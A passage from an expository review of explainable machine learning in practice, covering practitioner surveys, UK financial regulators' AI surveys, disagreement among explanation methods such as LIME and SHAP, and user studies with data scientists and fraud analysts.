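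The answers give some reason for caution. Of the 34 respondents, 26 found the method at least moderately helpful and 15 did not know how to check its quality, so at least seven must belong to both groups (26 + 15 − 34 = 7). These people may have been right that the explanations helped, since even a partly wrong explanation is useful if it prompts an engineer to look at the right data. But an engineer who cannot check explanations will not notice when one has led to a false conclusion, and will probably remember that project as a success too.

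In Dhaini and colleagues' interviews, 11 of the 15 participants did not consider their methods sufficient. This finding can be true alongside the result it seems to contradict, because a method can help with one project and still fall short of what its user needs.

The nine people who had used only readable models were more satisfied. Seven said the models had helped significantly, and the other two said moderately. Six had chosen their method because rigorous research backed it. With only nine people, the higher satisfaction could well be due to chance, and they may also have had easier problems. Three of the nine still had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users.

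### What UK financial firms report

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey financial firms about their use of AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports the third survey, which 118 firms answered, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. Three-quarters of the firms used AI, and 81% of those, or about 72 firms, used some explanation method. The most common methods were feature importance (72%), which the Bank describes as a general ranking of features, and Shapley values (64%). More than half of the firms used three or more methods.

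These figures show that explanation methods are common in finance, but not how much firms use them. Large UK banks had a median of 39 AI uses and large international banks had a median of 49, and a bank that ran SHAP on just one of its uses could presumably answer yes. The firms were also answering their own regulators, so they had some reason to present themselves as careful, even though the Bank published only anonymous totals.

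The firms were less confident that they understood their systems. Of those that used AI or planned to within three years, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the technology and 34% a complete one. A firm that reported a complete understanding may know how a model was built and tested without knowing why it refused a particular applicant. The true share with only a partial understanding may be higher than 46%, since admitting to one doesn't improve a firm's standing with its regulator.

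The Bank attributes the gap largely to models from outside suppliers, which firms understood less well than their own. Explanation methods can only partly close it. LIME and Kernel SHAP need only inputs and outputs, so a firm can run them on a credit model it has bought if the supplier allows thousands of queries. Tree SHAP needs access to the decision trees and influence functions need the training data, so a firm depends on the supplier to provide these.

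Firms have since come to rely more on suppliers. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part in the fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), and that 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material (most important to their business), up from 35% in 2024. Limited transparency held back the use of external systems, according to 34% of respondents. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), adds that only 24% of firms claimed an in-depth understanding of these third-party systems, while 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier.

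A bank that relies on such assurances faces an obstacle before it can choose between LIME and SHAP. Its auditor can question the people who built the model only if the contract provides for it, whereas the auditors in Hong and colleagues' interviews did have access to the model's builders.

The types of system have changed as well. In 2024 gradient boosting was the most common type of model, with 32% of uses, and Tree SHAP was designed for such models. By 2026, according to DIGIT, generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. A chart of feature contributions is much less informative about a chatbot's answer than about a credit score, so the 2024 figures for feature importance and Shapley values may already be a poor guide to how firms explain most of their systems.

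The regulators warn against comparing the years directly, because the respondents and the scope of the questions changed. The law firm Burges Salmon describes the latest survey as voluntary and says that all firms were encouraged to respond (*Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026). Firms with little interest in AI had less reason to respond.

In 2024 the regulators also asked firms what constrained their use of AI, apart from regulation. "Appropriate transparency and explainability" was among the top three constraints. It was a large constraint for 16% of firms, a medium one for 38% and a small one for 25%. A shortage of skilled people was a large constraint for more firms (25%). The two constraints are connected because firms need skilled people to produce and check explanations.

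### Why compliance looks rare in one study and common in another

Only three of Moshkovitz and colleagues' 34 respondents gave compliance as a goal, but a very large proportion of Hong and colleagues' interviewees named it as a main reason for needing interpretability. The difference probably comes mostly from who took part. Hong and colleagues interviewed people at companies, some in banking and healthcare, where an auditor or regulator can stop a model. An academic explaining a model for a journal article usually has no regulator to satisfy.

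The six industry respondents are too few to show how common compliance is as a goal in industry. Three people mentioned it, but Moshkovitz and colleagues do not break the answers down by employer, so those three could include anywhere from none to half of the industry respondents.

The answers also depend on the form of the question. Questionnaire respondents described one recent project, while interviewees could draw on everything they had done at work. The goals respondents could choose from also overlap. The principal data scientist in Hong and colleagues' study gave plots to audit and compliance staff until they trusted his team, so he could have ticked "enhancing trust", "compliance" or both.

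The UK survey does not resolve this, because the Bank of England gives no figures for why firms explain their models. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed only people with direct experience of explanation methods, so they could not measure how many people had never tried one. The UK survey also included firms that use none, which made up about a fifth of those using AI.

How much a group values explanations also depends on the alternatives. In Naveed, Grundy and colleagues' survey, explanations came last among the possible improvements to monitoring. In a poll of 300 bank executives in 31 countries, reported in EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026), 63% said they would consider less transparent AI if it performed better. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software to banks, sponsored the poll, and executives who would consider such a system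 might not choose it. Still, the result suggests that executives who call explainability essential may not insist on it when a better-performing system is available.

Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarises a global survey in which lack of explainability was among the top-ranked risks. However, regulators, firms and vendors had distinctly different views of the key risks. An average across the three groups would hide this disagreement, which matters to a bank that has to satisfy a regulator with a model bought from a vendor.

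## When explanation methods contradict each other

Many firms in the Bank of England's 2024 survey used several explanation methods. Two methods can give different explanations of the same prediction, even when both are sound and the software works as intended.

### One prediction with several correct explanations

Suppose a bank's model gives applicants the maximum risk score of 1 if they have missed a payment in the past year or have a court judgment for debt. The formula is f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), where x₁ is 1 for a missed payment, x₂ is 1 for a court judgment, and each is otherwise 0. The applicant whose score needs explaining has both (1, 1), and the baseline applicant has neither (0, 0). *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network that behaves the same way to show how some methods overlook important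 features.

At (1, 1) the features add up to 2, well above the cap of 1, so a slight change to either leaves the score at 1 and both gradients are zero. The Shapley calculation starts from the baseline and adds the features one at a time. Whichever feature is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature a share of ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.5.

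Other calculations give different results again:

| Calculation | Result for each feature |
|---|---|
| Gradient: change the feature slightly | 0 |
| Occlusion: remove the feature and keep the other | 0 |
| LIME, if each removed feature halves an example's weight | 0.33 |
| Shapley value: average over both orders | 0.5 |
| Add the feature to the baseline on its own | 1 |

Every figure in the table is correct. If the applicant asks whether clearing the court judgment would help, the zeros correctly show that it would not, because the missed payment alone keeps the score at 1. But an auditor who saw only the zeros might conclude that the model ignores court judgments.

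*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and gradients, all fit a linear model to the complicated one. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the error of the fit. The paper's "no free lunch" theorem shows that however well an explanation fits one set of altered inputs, it will fit some other set badly, unless the model is as simple as the explanation. In the example, a gradient of zero describes the model perfectly near (1, 1) but badly near the baseline.

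### Correlated features, baselines and random sampling

Correlation between features can produce two different Shapley values. Suppose a model's output is simply a postcode score, and the model never uses the applicant's ethnic group. Both variables are standardised (average 0, standard deviation 1), their correlation is 0.8, and this applicant has a value of 1 on each. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, distinguish two ways to calculate the expected output when the analyst knows only some of the features:

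- The interventional version ignores the correlation. Knowing the ethnic group alone leaves the expected output at 0, so the postcode gets 1 and the ethnic group gets 0.
- The observational version uses the correlation. Knowing the ethnic group alone raises the expected output to 0.8. The postcode gets ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.6 and the ethnic group gets ½[(0.8 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.4.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and then set the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, so that version is better for telling applicants what affects their score. In a simulation with 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined the response to a drug, the observational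 ranking found more of those 40, so it is better for learning about the world through a model. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* points out that giving credit to an unused feature can also help reveal that a model relies on a proxy, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnic group.

Explanations can also differ because they use different baselines. In the earlier loan example, a different comparison group changed the shares of income and debt. In the court-judgment example, comparing the applicant with someone who has missed a payment but has no judgment would reduce both Shapley values to zero, because that person's score is already 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider such differences a failure only if analysts leave the baseline unstated or present their result as the only possible one. *On the Disagreement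 in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which concerns flood detection from radar images, cites a complaint that geoscientists often neglect the choice of baseline.

LIME and Kernel SHAP both use random sampling, which adds meaningless differences between explanations. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's sampling variability was 2.5 to 4.6 times that of SHAP, which fits practitioners' complaints that LIME is unstable. Taking more samples reduces this variation, but not the differences caused by correlated features or the choice of baseline.

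Explanations can also change when a team replaces its model. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), models of different types can make the same predictions but produce different attributions. A bank that switched to another type of model could therefore have to give applicants new reasons, even if every decision stayed the same.

### What data scientists count as disagreement

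Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, held 30-minute interviews with 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Krishna and colleagues recruited them through the explainability groups of three US companies in technology and finance, so these figures are probably higher than they would be among data scientists in general.

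Almost all the participants (24) said that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. Instead, they looked at which features ranked highest, usually the top five to ten, and at the features' order and direction. One participant had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose method A ranks an applicant's top three features as income, debt and age, while method B ranks them as debt, tenure (time in the current job) and income. The model has only these four features, so tenure comes last for A and age last for B. Debt raises the risk under both methods, but income raises it under one and lowers it under the other.

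| Measure | Definition | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same direction | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient for a chosen set of features, here all four | 0 |
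| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs from the chosen set that both methods put in the same order | 3/6 |

Feature agreement is |T(A) ∩ T(B)| / k, where T is the set of top k features. The lists share income and debt, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement is 0 because no feature has the same position in both lists. The positions differ by 2 for income, 1 for debt, 1 for age and 2 for tenure, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6(4 + 1 + 1 + 4) / (4 × 15) = 0.

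Feature agreement can be misleadingly high when there are few features to choose from. Two lists of three features drawn from the same four must share at least two, so the lowest possible agreement here is 2/3.

### How much the methods disagreed

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input) and Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input).

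| Data | Models | Example of the results |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS: 4,937 criminal defendants, 7 features | Logistic regression, neural network, two types of tree model | For the neural network, 14 of 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants |
| German Credit: 1,000 loan applicants, 20 features | The same four types | Rank agreement lower than for COMPAS |
| AG News: 127,600 sentences | Neural network for text | Rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs |
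| ImageNet: about 1.4 million images | Neural network for images | Rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad |

The two ImageNet figures can't be compared because LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked segments of each image, while the gradient methods ranked individual pixels. Sampling probably explains little of the disagreement in the table, since the researchers used either enough samples for the results to stabilize or far more than earlier work recommended.

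On COMPAS, feature agreement was somewhat higher than most of the other measures, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Two such lists must share at least three features, and random lists would average 0.71 agreement. The low rank agreement on text is harder to dismiss, because someone who reads only the first few highlighted words would see quite different lists depending on the method.

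The methods also differ in practice. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) compares the six-feature explanations that analysts received for transactions. SHAP and LIME shared 41.0% of their features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter, a method for tree models, shared only 23.5%.

### How people chose between conflicting explanations

In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS neural network, deliberately choosing pairs that disagreed strongly. Twelve participants worked in industry and 13 were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. In 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Whenever they saw any disagreement, they had to say which explanation they would rely on, or that it depended.

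Kernel SHAP was the favourite, chosen in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, against 7.0% for the gradient multiplied by the input. Participants gave three main kinds of reason:

- One method was better in principle, for example because it had a stronger theory or was newer (33%).
- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME or SHAP suits data in tables (23%).

None of these reasons shows which explanation better described the network, partly because the study gave participants charts and short descriptions but no model to test.

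The researchers also asked about participants' own work, where 14 of the 19 who answered had met such disagreements. Of those 14, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as using their favourite method, five had no clear way to decide, and two would use a measure such as fidelity to the model. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of participants used ad hoc rules or were unsure, but that is 12 of these 14 people, not of all 25 participants. Even if the 14 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 96%.

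People without technical training may not try to resolve the conflict. In a study by Xuan and colleagues, participants who saw several explanations of a credit-card decision often settled on one and disregarded those that conflicted with it.

### The reply that conflict is expected

Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attributions is correct usually makes no sense, because the methods calculate different quantities. In a linear model, for example, the gradient for income is its coefficient β, which is the same for every applicant. The interventional Shapley value is β(x − μ), where x is the applicant's income and μ is the average, so it is zero for anyone with an average income. The two methods can therefore rank income differently even when both are calculated correctly.

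They recommend that analysts check four things in order:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare the baselines and the treatment of missing features.
3. Measure each method's sampling error against a longer run.
4. Report a real disagreement only if everything else matches.

A team that built its own model could run these checks in a reasonable time, especially for tree models, because Tree SHAP needs no sampling. A bank that bought its model may receive a chart from the supplier without learning which baseline it uses. Even when the checks explain the conflict, a loan officer with two charts still has to decide which one to use. Most of the interviewed data scientists already knew the numbers were not comparable, but still wanted the methods to agree on the most important features.

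### Choosing a method by task

Han and colleagues propose that any explanation method should, at minimum, be able to recover the bank's model exactly when that model is linear. This requirement rules out some methods for some types of data, but the bank can't use it to determine which method will help a loan officer.

To find out, the bank could test the candidates on the officers' real work, as *How can I choose an explainer?* recommends. This is probably the best approach for a model that handles thousands of similar cases, but it may be too much work for a small team with a new model every few months. Scoring explanations by computer takes less work, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* warns that users face a confusing choice of scores. Sarpong and Commey cite research in which the method ranked highest by one score was often ranked lowest by another.

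A bank may need more than one explanation of the same decision. An applicant needs the interventional Shapley values, which leave out features the model does not use, while an analyst looking for proxies for ethnic group may prefer the observational ones. The bank would then have two conflicting charts, each suited to its purpose, and would need to label them clearly.

### Using a readable model instead

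Rudin advises using models that are interpretable by design, which would remove the need to approximate the model. Krishna and colleagues' results give this advice some support. Their logistic regression was slightly more accurate than the neural network on both COMPAS (75% against 73%) and German Credit (65% against 64%), so a simpler model could have replaced the network whose explanations participants in the online study were choosing between.

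But the tree models did better. Both reached 79% on COMPAS, and the best reached 73% on German Credit. The German Credit test set had only 200 applicants, so some of the 8-point gap there could be chance. A lender would need to repeat the comparison on its own data, with a carefully built readable model, before giving up either accuracy or readability.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) also supports Rudin's position, with a theoretical argument. It concludes that common local explanations give a user no new information about a model that could be arbitrarily complicated. They are informative only if the user can assume that the model is simple or robust.

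Explanations can still conflict when a model is readable, because the two versions of the Shapley value differ even for a linear model. Anyone can read its coefficients, but to answer an applicant who asks "why me?", the bank still has to choose someone to compare them with. The advice to use a readable model also does little for teams that work with images or large language models, or whose supplier offers only a complicated model.

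### Reducing and reporting disagreement

Another approach is to divide the data into groups within which the methods agree. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement to interactions and dependence between features. Its software builds a small decision tree in which each split brings two explanations as close together as possible.

In the court-judgment example, the software could split applicants by whether they have a judgment. A missed payment raises the score from 0 to 1 for applicants without a judgment and adds nothing for those with one. Occlusion and Shapley values agree within each group, and these two results describe the model better than a single value of 0 or 0.5 does.

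Herbinger and colleagues tested the method on hourly bike rentals. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so separating the two kinds of day removed much of the conflict about the effect of the hour. Three levels of splits, which create at most eight groups, left 2% to 16% of the original disagreement, depending on the model and the explanations compared. The method works less well when effects change smoothly, because it needs many groups. Agreement doesn't guarantee that an explanation is useful, and the researchers did not test whether the grouped explanations helped people make better decisions.

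*XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a source of insight and argues for tools to compare explanations. This approach may suit an engineer who has time to investigate, but Xuan and colleagues' results suggest that customers would pick one explanation and ignore the rest.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist that covers the output, features, baseline, treatment of missing features, sampling and known weaknesses. Their one-paragraph example for a credit model uses 1,000 reference cases as the baseline and includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. A bank could add such a paragraph to its model documentation with little effort, but no professional body has adopted the checklist as a standard.

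### Picking the explanation that suits the firm

When several explanations are defensible, a firm can choose the one it likes best. In the postcode example, it could publish the interventional Shapley values and truthfully state that ethnic group contributed nothing. The observational values would give ethnic group 40% of the total and prompt questions about the postcode.

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, survey ways a provider could adapt explanations to its own benefit. Some involve tampering with the model or the data, and others use only the explanation step. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) covers the same risk for counterfactuals, where a bank can often choose which of many possible changes to suggest.

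Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates against real people but LIME and Kernel SHAP produce innocent-looking explanations. Both methods test the model on unrealistic cases that they generate, so a dishonest developer can hide the discrimination by building a model that behaves differently on those cases.

This research shows that firms could manipulate explanations, but it doesn't show that they do. The evidence about what they actually do is indirect and does not suggest bad intent. Half of the 14 people who had encountered conflicting explanations at work used personal rules of thumb to choose between them, and Organisation A in Bhatt and colleagues' study preferred Shapley values partly because LIME's results clashed with intuition. A team that chooses this way can end up with the most convenient explanation without anyone intending to mislead.

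A bank can reduce the risk by deciding on the method, the baseline and how to treat correlated features before it sees any results. It should also keep the results of every method it ran, because Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers the explanation a firm reports but not the ones it discarded. An auditor with access to the model could then repeat the analysis with other settings. An applicant who receives a single explanation can't find out whether another method would have given a different one.

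## Tests of how practitioners use explanation tools

A team that has settled on one explanation can still misread it. People who misread a chart seldom realize it, so some researchers have tested practitioners by giving them a tool and a task with known answers. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) is an early example.

### Faults hidden in census data

Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about the problems they meet in their daily work. Five of the six problems they described concerned the data, such as missing values that someone had filled in badly. The researchers then built all six problems into an exercise and watched 11 practitioners work through it in a contextual inquiry.

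The models used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants used a generalised additive model. For a yes-or-no outcome, this model adds up curves in the formula ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_M(x_M), where p is the predicted probability and f₁ might be the curve for age. Its charts show these curves, so they display exactly what the model computes. The other five participants used SHAP charts of a gradient-boosting model, which can't be read directly. The two models were about equally accurate (90.7% and 90.4%).

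| Problem | How the researchers included it | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled missing values | Set age to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | 4 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, as a category and as a number | 3 |
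| Arbitrary grouping | Replaced weekly working hours with four broad bands | 3 |
| Too few cases to debug from | Asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 |

Participants noticed about two and a half of the six problems on average. Scores were high for outdated data and debugging because the questions almost revealed the problem. For the other four problems, the 11 participants noticed the problem in 11 of 44 cases. The marking was also generous, since any sign of confusion or suspicion in an answer about the affected feature counted as noticing the problem.

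The charts showed the fault in the age data as a spike at exactly 38. One participant saw the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another checked SHAP's result for age with a statistical test and concluded, "All's good!" The test matched SHAP's result because both used the same faulty data.

Several participants trusted the tools because they were popular. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". On average, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Kaur and colleagues call this over-reliance "misuse". Two participants used the tools too little. One of them could not work out how SHAP calculated its scores and began to doubt everything the charts showed.

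All 11 participants had a tool, so the exercise cannot show whether the tools helped. Perhaps none of them would have noticed the 38-year-olds without a chart.

### How well people read the charts

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with some machine-learning experience, recruited through company mailing lists and social media. Participants saw pictures of the charts from the same two tools. Those with the additive model read the charts more accurately, felt more confident and reported less mental effort than those with SHAP. The two groups had different models and chart designs, so Shapley values themselves may not be the cause of SHAP's worse results.

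The researchers asked participants to describe the score axis on each chart, but few in either group could say what the charts measured.

| Description of the score axis | Chart of one prediction | Chart of one feature | Chart of the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

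The question was hard because the score is a contribution to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so the same score can mean different changes in probability. For example, a score of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, which raises a probability of 30% to about 46% but a probability of 5% only to about 10%. An engineer can see that age matters without knowing this, but participants often mistook the scores for the model's predictions. A loan officer who made that mistake would read a debt score of 0.7 as a 70% risk of default.

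About half of the participants saw altered explanations, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, especially if they had the additive model. But they rated the explanations as no less reasonable, and were about as willing to deploy the model. One participant justified an altered chart with a story about an educated, married person in a full-time job, which "makes actual sense".

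Across all groups, about two-thirds of participants leaned towards deployment. This was only a rating on a questionnaire, and people might be more careful with a model they were responsible for. Participants with more machine-learning experience read the charts better and were less willing to deploy.

### Better answers without ready-made charts

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added the comparison that the earlier study lacked. They pre-registered their experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data. The 119 participants were data scientists, engineers, researchers and others with experience of machine learning. They worked in an online notebook with the same census data, including the false ages and the duplicated education feature.

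All participants answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which feature to remove and what change would reverse a prediction. The control group had an ordinary model with no explanation tool. Two groups had charts, one from an additive model and the other from SHAP. The last two groups had interactive tools for editing and comparing cases, one using Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and the other Google's What-If Tool.

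| Group | People | Minutes on the questions | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25 | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59.2% |
| Additive model | 24 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44.2% |
| SHAP | 25 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42.4% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 40.9% |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 41.7% |

People with a tool spent about a fifth as much time as people without one and averaged 42% correct. Kaur and colleagues describe them as 17% less accurate, but the gap is 17 percentage points. Group membership accounted for 12% of the variation in accuracy, 13% in time, and 34% in both effort and hints. Kaur and colleagues call all four effects large, although those for accuracy and time are just below the 14% they give as the benchmark for a large effect.

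The control group also had some help with explanations. Its hints included some code, a link to explanation software and, for at least one question, a finished chart. The experiment therefore compares ready-made explanations with explanations that people had to look for or build themselves. Members of the control group more often wrote code and read documentation, which accounts for part of the gap in time.

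### Bounded rationality, or guessing

Kaur and colleagues attribute the result to bounded rationality, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon. Because people have limited time and attention, they often "satisfice", which means they stop at an answer that seems good enough without comparing all the alternatives. They can get such an answer from a clear chart almost immediately.

In one question, participants saw a chart of a single prediction with the result cut off and had to say what the model had predicted. The correct answer was a high income, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. A hasty reader might choose a low income after noticing the long negative bar for the intercept, the model's starting value. Someone relying on common sense might choose it because the person had never married. The researchers wrote wrong answers of both types for every question,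 and report that participants were mostly misled by those that the charts made look obvious.

But random guessing would have produced similar totals. Each question had five options, of which two counted as correct and three as plausible (one option was both). Someone who guessed would therefore choose a correct answer 40% of the time and a plausible one 60% of the time. The rates for the four tool groups were 42% and 60%. Not everyone can have guessed, since the group with the additive model chose the one option that was neither correct nor plausible 10% of the time, half as often as guessing would predict. Still, participants received a $25 gift card whatever their score, and some may have put in little effort. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that paying for performance might have improved the results. A professional whose job depends on the answer would probably also spend more than four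 minutes on it.

The groups with interactive tools were no more accurate than the groups with plain charts, although Kaur and colleagues had predicted that interactivity would make people explore more, think longer and answer better. The interactive groups also reported more effort, and one participant found the What-If Tool "extremely burdensome to navigate".

People who had spent more hours with explanation tools were slightly less likely to pick the wrong answer that a chart suggested, but they settled for plausible answers as often as anyone else. People also did no better with the additive model than with SHAP. Rudin advises using readable models of this kind, which remove the risk that an explanation misdescribes the model, but people can still misread their charts.

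Kaur and colleagues suggest that tools should require some effort from their users, such as writing code. Consistent with this, participants who were less confident and more suspicious of the data gave more accurate answers. But these correlations were weak (0.25 to 0.30), and sceptical people may simply be more careful, so making a tool harder to use might only annoy its users.

### Fraud analysts and real transactions

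Data scientists use explanations to examine a model, whereas end users need them to make decisions. *How can I choose an explainer?* reports an experiment that researchers at Feedzai, a fraud-detection software company, ran with three professional fraud analysts and real transactions from an online retailer. The retailer's system approves transactions with low risk scores, rejects those with high scores, and sends the uncertain ones in between to people.

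The analysts first judged transactions from the data alone, then with the model's score as well, and finally with the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six features that contributed most, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it. The researchers used 200 transactions for each of the first two stages and 300 for each explanation method.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per decision |
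|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and the explanations appear to have restored much of the lost accuracy. However, none of the three explanation methods differed significantly from the score alone, and the analysts were less accurate with each of them than with the data alone.

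These accuracy figures are low partly because the researchers chose a sample in which half the transactions were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the retailer's real review queue. Random guessing would have scored 50% on this sample. The analysts approved roughly three-quarters of the transactions, which would be reasonable in their normal work but guaranteed many errors here.

### Counting money instead of errors

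In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. They recruited the same three analysts, kept the real fraud rate of 15% and used 500 transactions for each condition. The analysts could now escalate a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Two new conditions used fake explanations, which listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

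The researchers also changed the main outcome. Accuracy counts every error equally, but a retailer loses more from some errors than from others. After looking at the retailer's data and talking to the analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated the costs. For a $100 order, they are as follows:

- Approving a fraudulent order costs $300, which covers the lost goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.
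- Blocking a legitimate order costs $80. The retailer has a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing $300 of future business.
- Approving a legitimate order is worth $400, counting the same $300 of future business.

The outcome is the share of possible revenue lost to the analysts' errors. For an order of value v, approving a fraud counts as a loss of 3v, and blocking a legitimate order counts as a loss of 0.8v. The total loss is divided by the possible revenue, which is the sum of 4v over all legitimate orders. An analyst who approved everything would be 85% accurate, better than the real analysts in any condition. But if fraudulent and legitimate orders had the same average value, that analyst would lose about 13% of the possible revenue (0.15 × 3 / (0.85 × 4)), more than the real analysts did.

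| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
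| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

Analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue, because they blocked fewer legitimate orders and missed more fraud than they did with the score alone. These differences could be due to chance, since no explanation method differed significantly from the score alone in accuracy or revenue.

The score itself now raised accuracy significantly, after lowering it in the first experiment. It did not significantly reduce lost revenue, because it mainly prevented the cheaper error of blocking legitimate orders. It also made decisions about 28 seconds faster. About 22 of those seconds came from a fall in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2%, because the times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated transaction.

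Explanations again slowed the analysts down, significantly so for SHAP and TreeInterpreter. They also made the analysts feel more certain. Analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The fake explanations did not make them feel more certain, so the analysts could tell that something was wrong with those explanations. But they performed about as well with the fake explanations as with the real ones, which suggests that the real ones gave them little useful information.

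Amarasinghe and colleagues say their conclusions are drastically different from those of the first experiment, and describe the accuracy gain from explanations in that experiment as statistically significant. The paper on the first experiment reports that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The two experiments therefore agree more closely on whether explanations improve accuracy than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest.

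Neither experiment can rule out a moderate effect. In the follow-up, only about 75 of the 500 transactions in each condition were fraudulent. The 95% range for SHAP's effect on the share of fraud caught, compared with the score alone, runs from about 27 percentage points worse to 5 points better. The analysts also completed the stages in a fixed order, with the fake explanations last, so practice may have affected the comparison. One analyst described ignoring explanations that made no sense and working faster as a result.

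The choice of transactions may have limited how much explanations could help. Analysts see only cases where the model's prediction is uncertain, and its reasons are probably weakest there. An explanation might be more useful for a confident prediction that is wrong, but the retailer's system decides those cases without an analyst.

### A larger test, and a possible success

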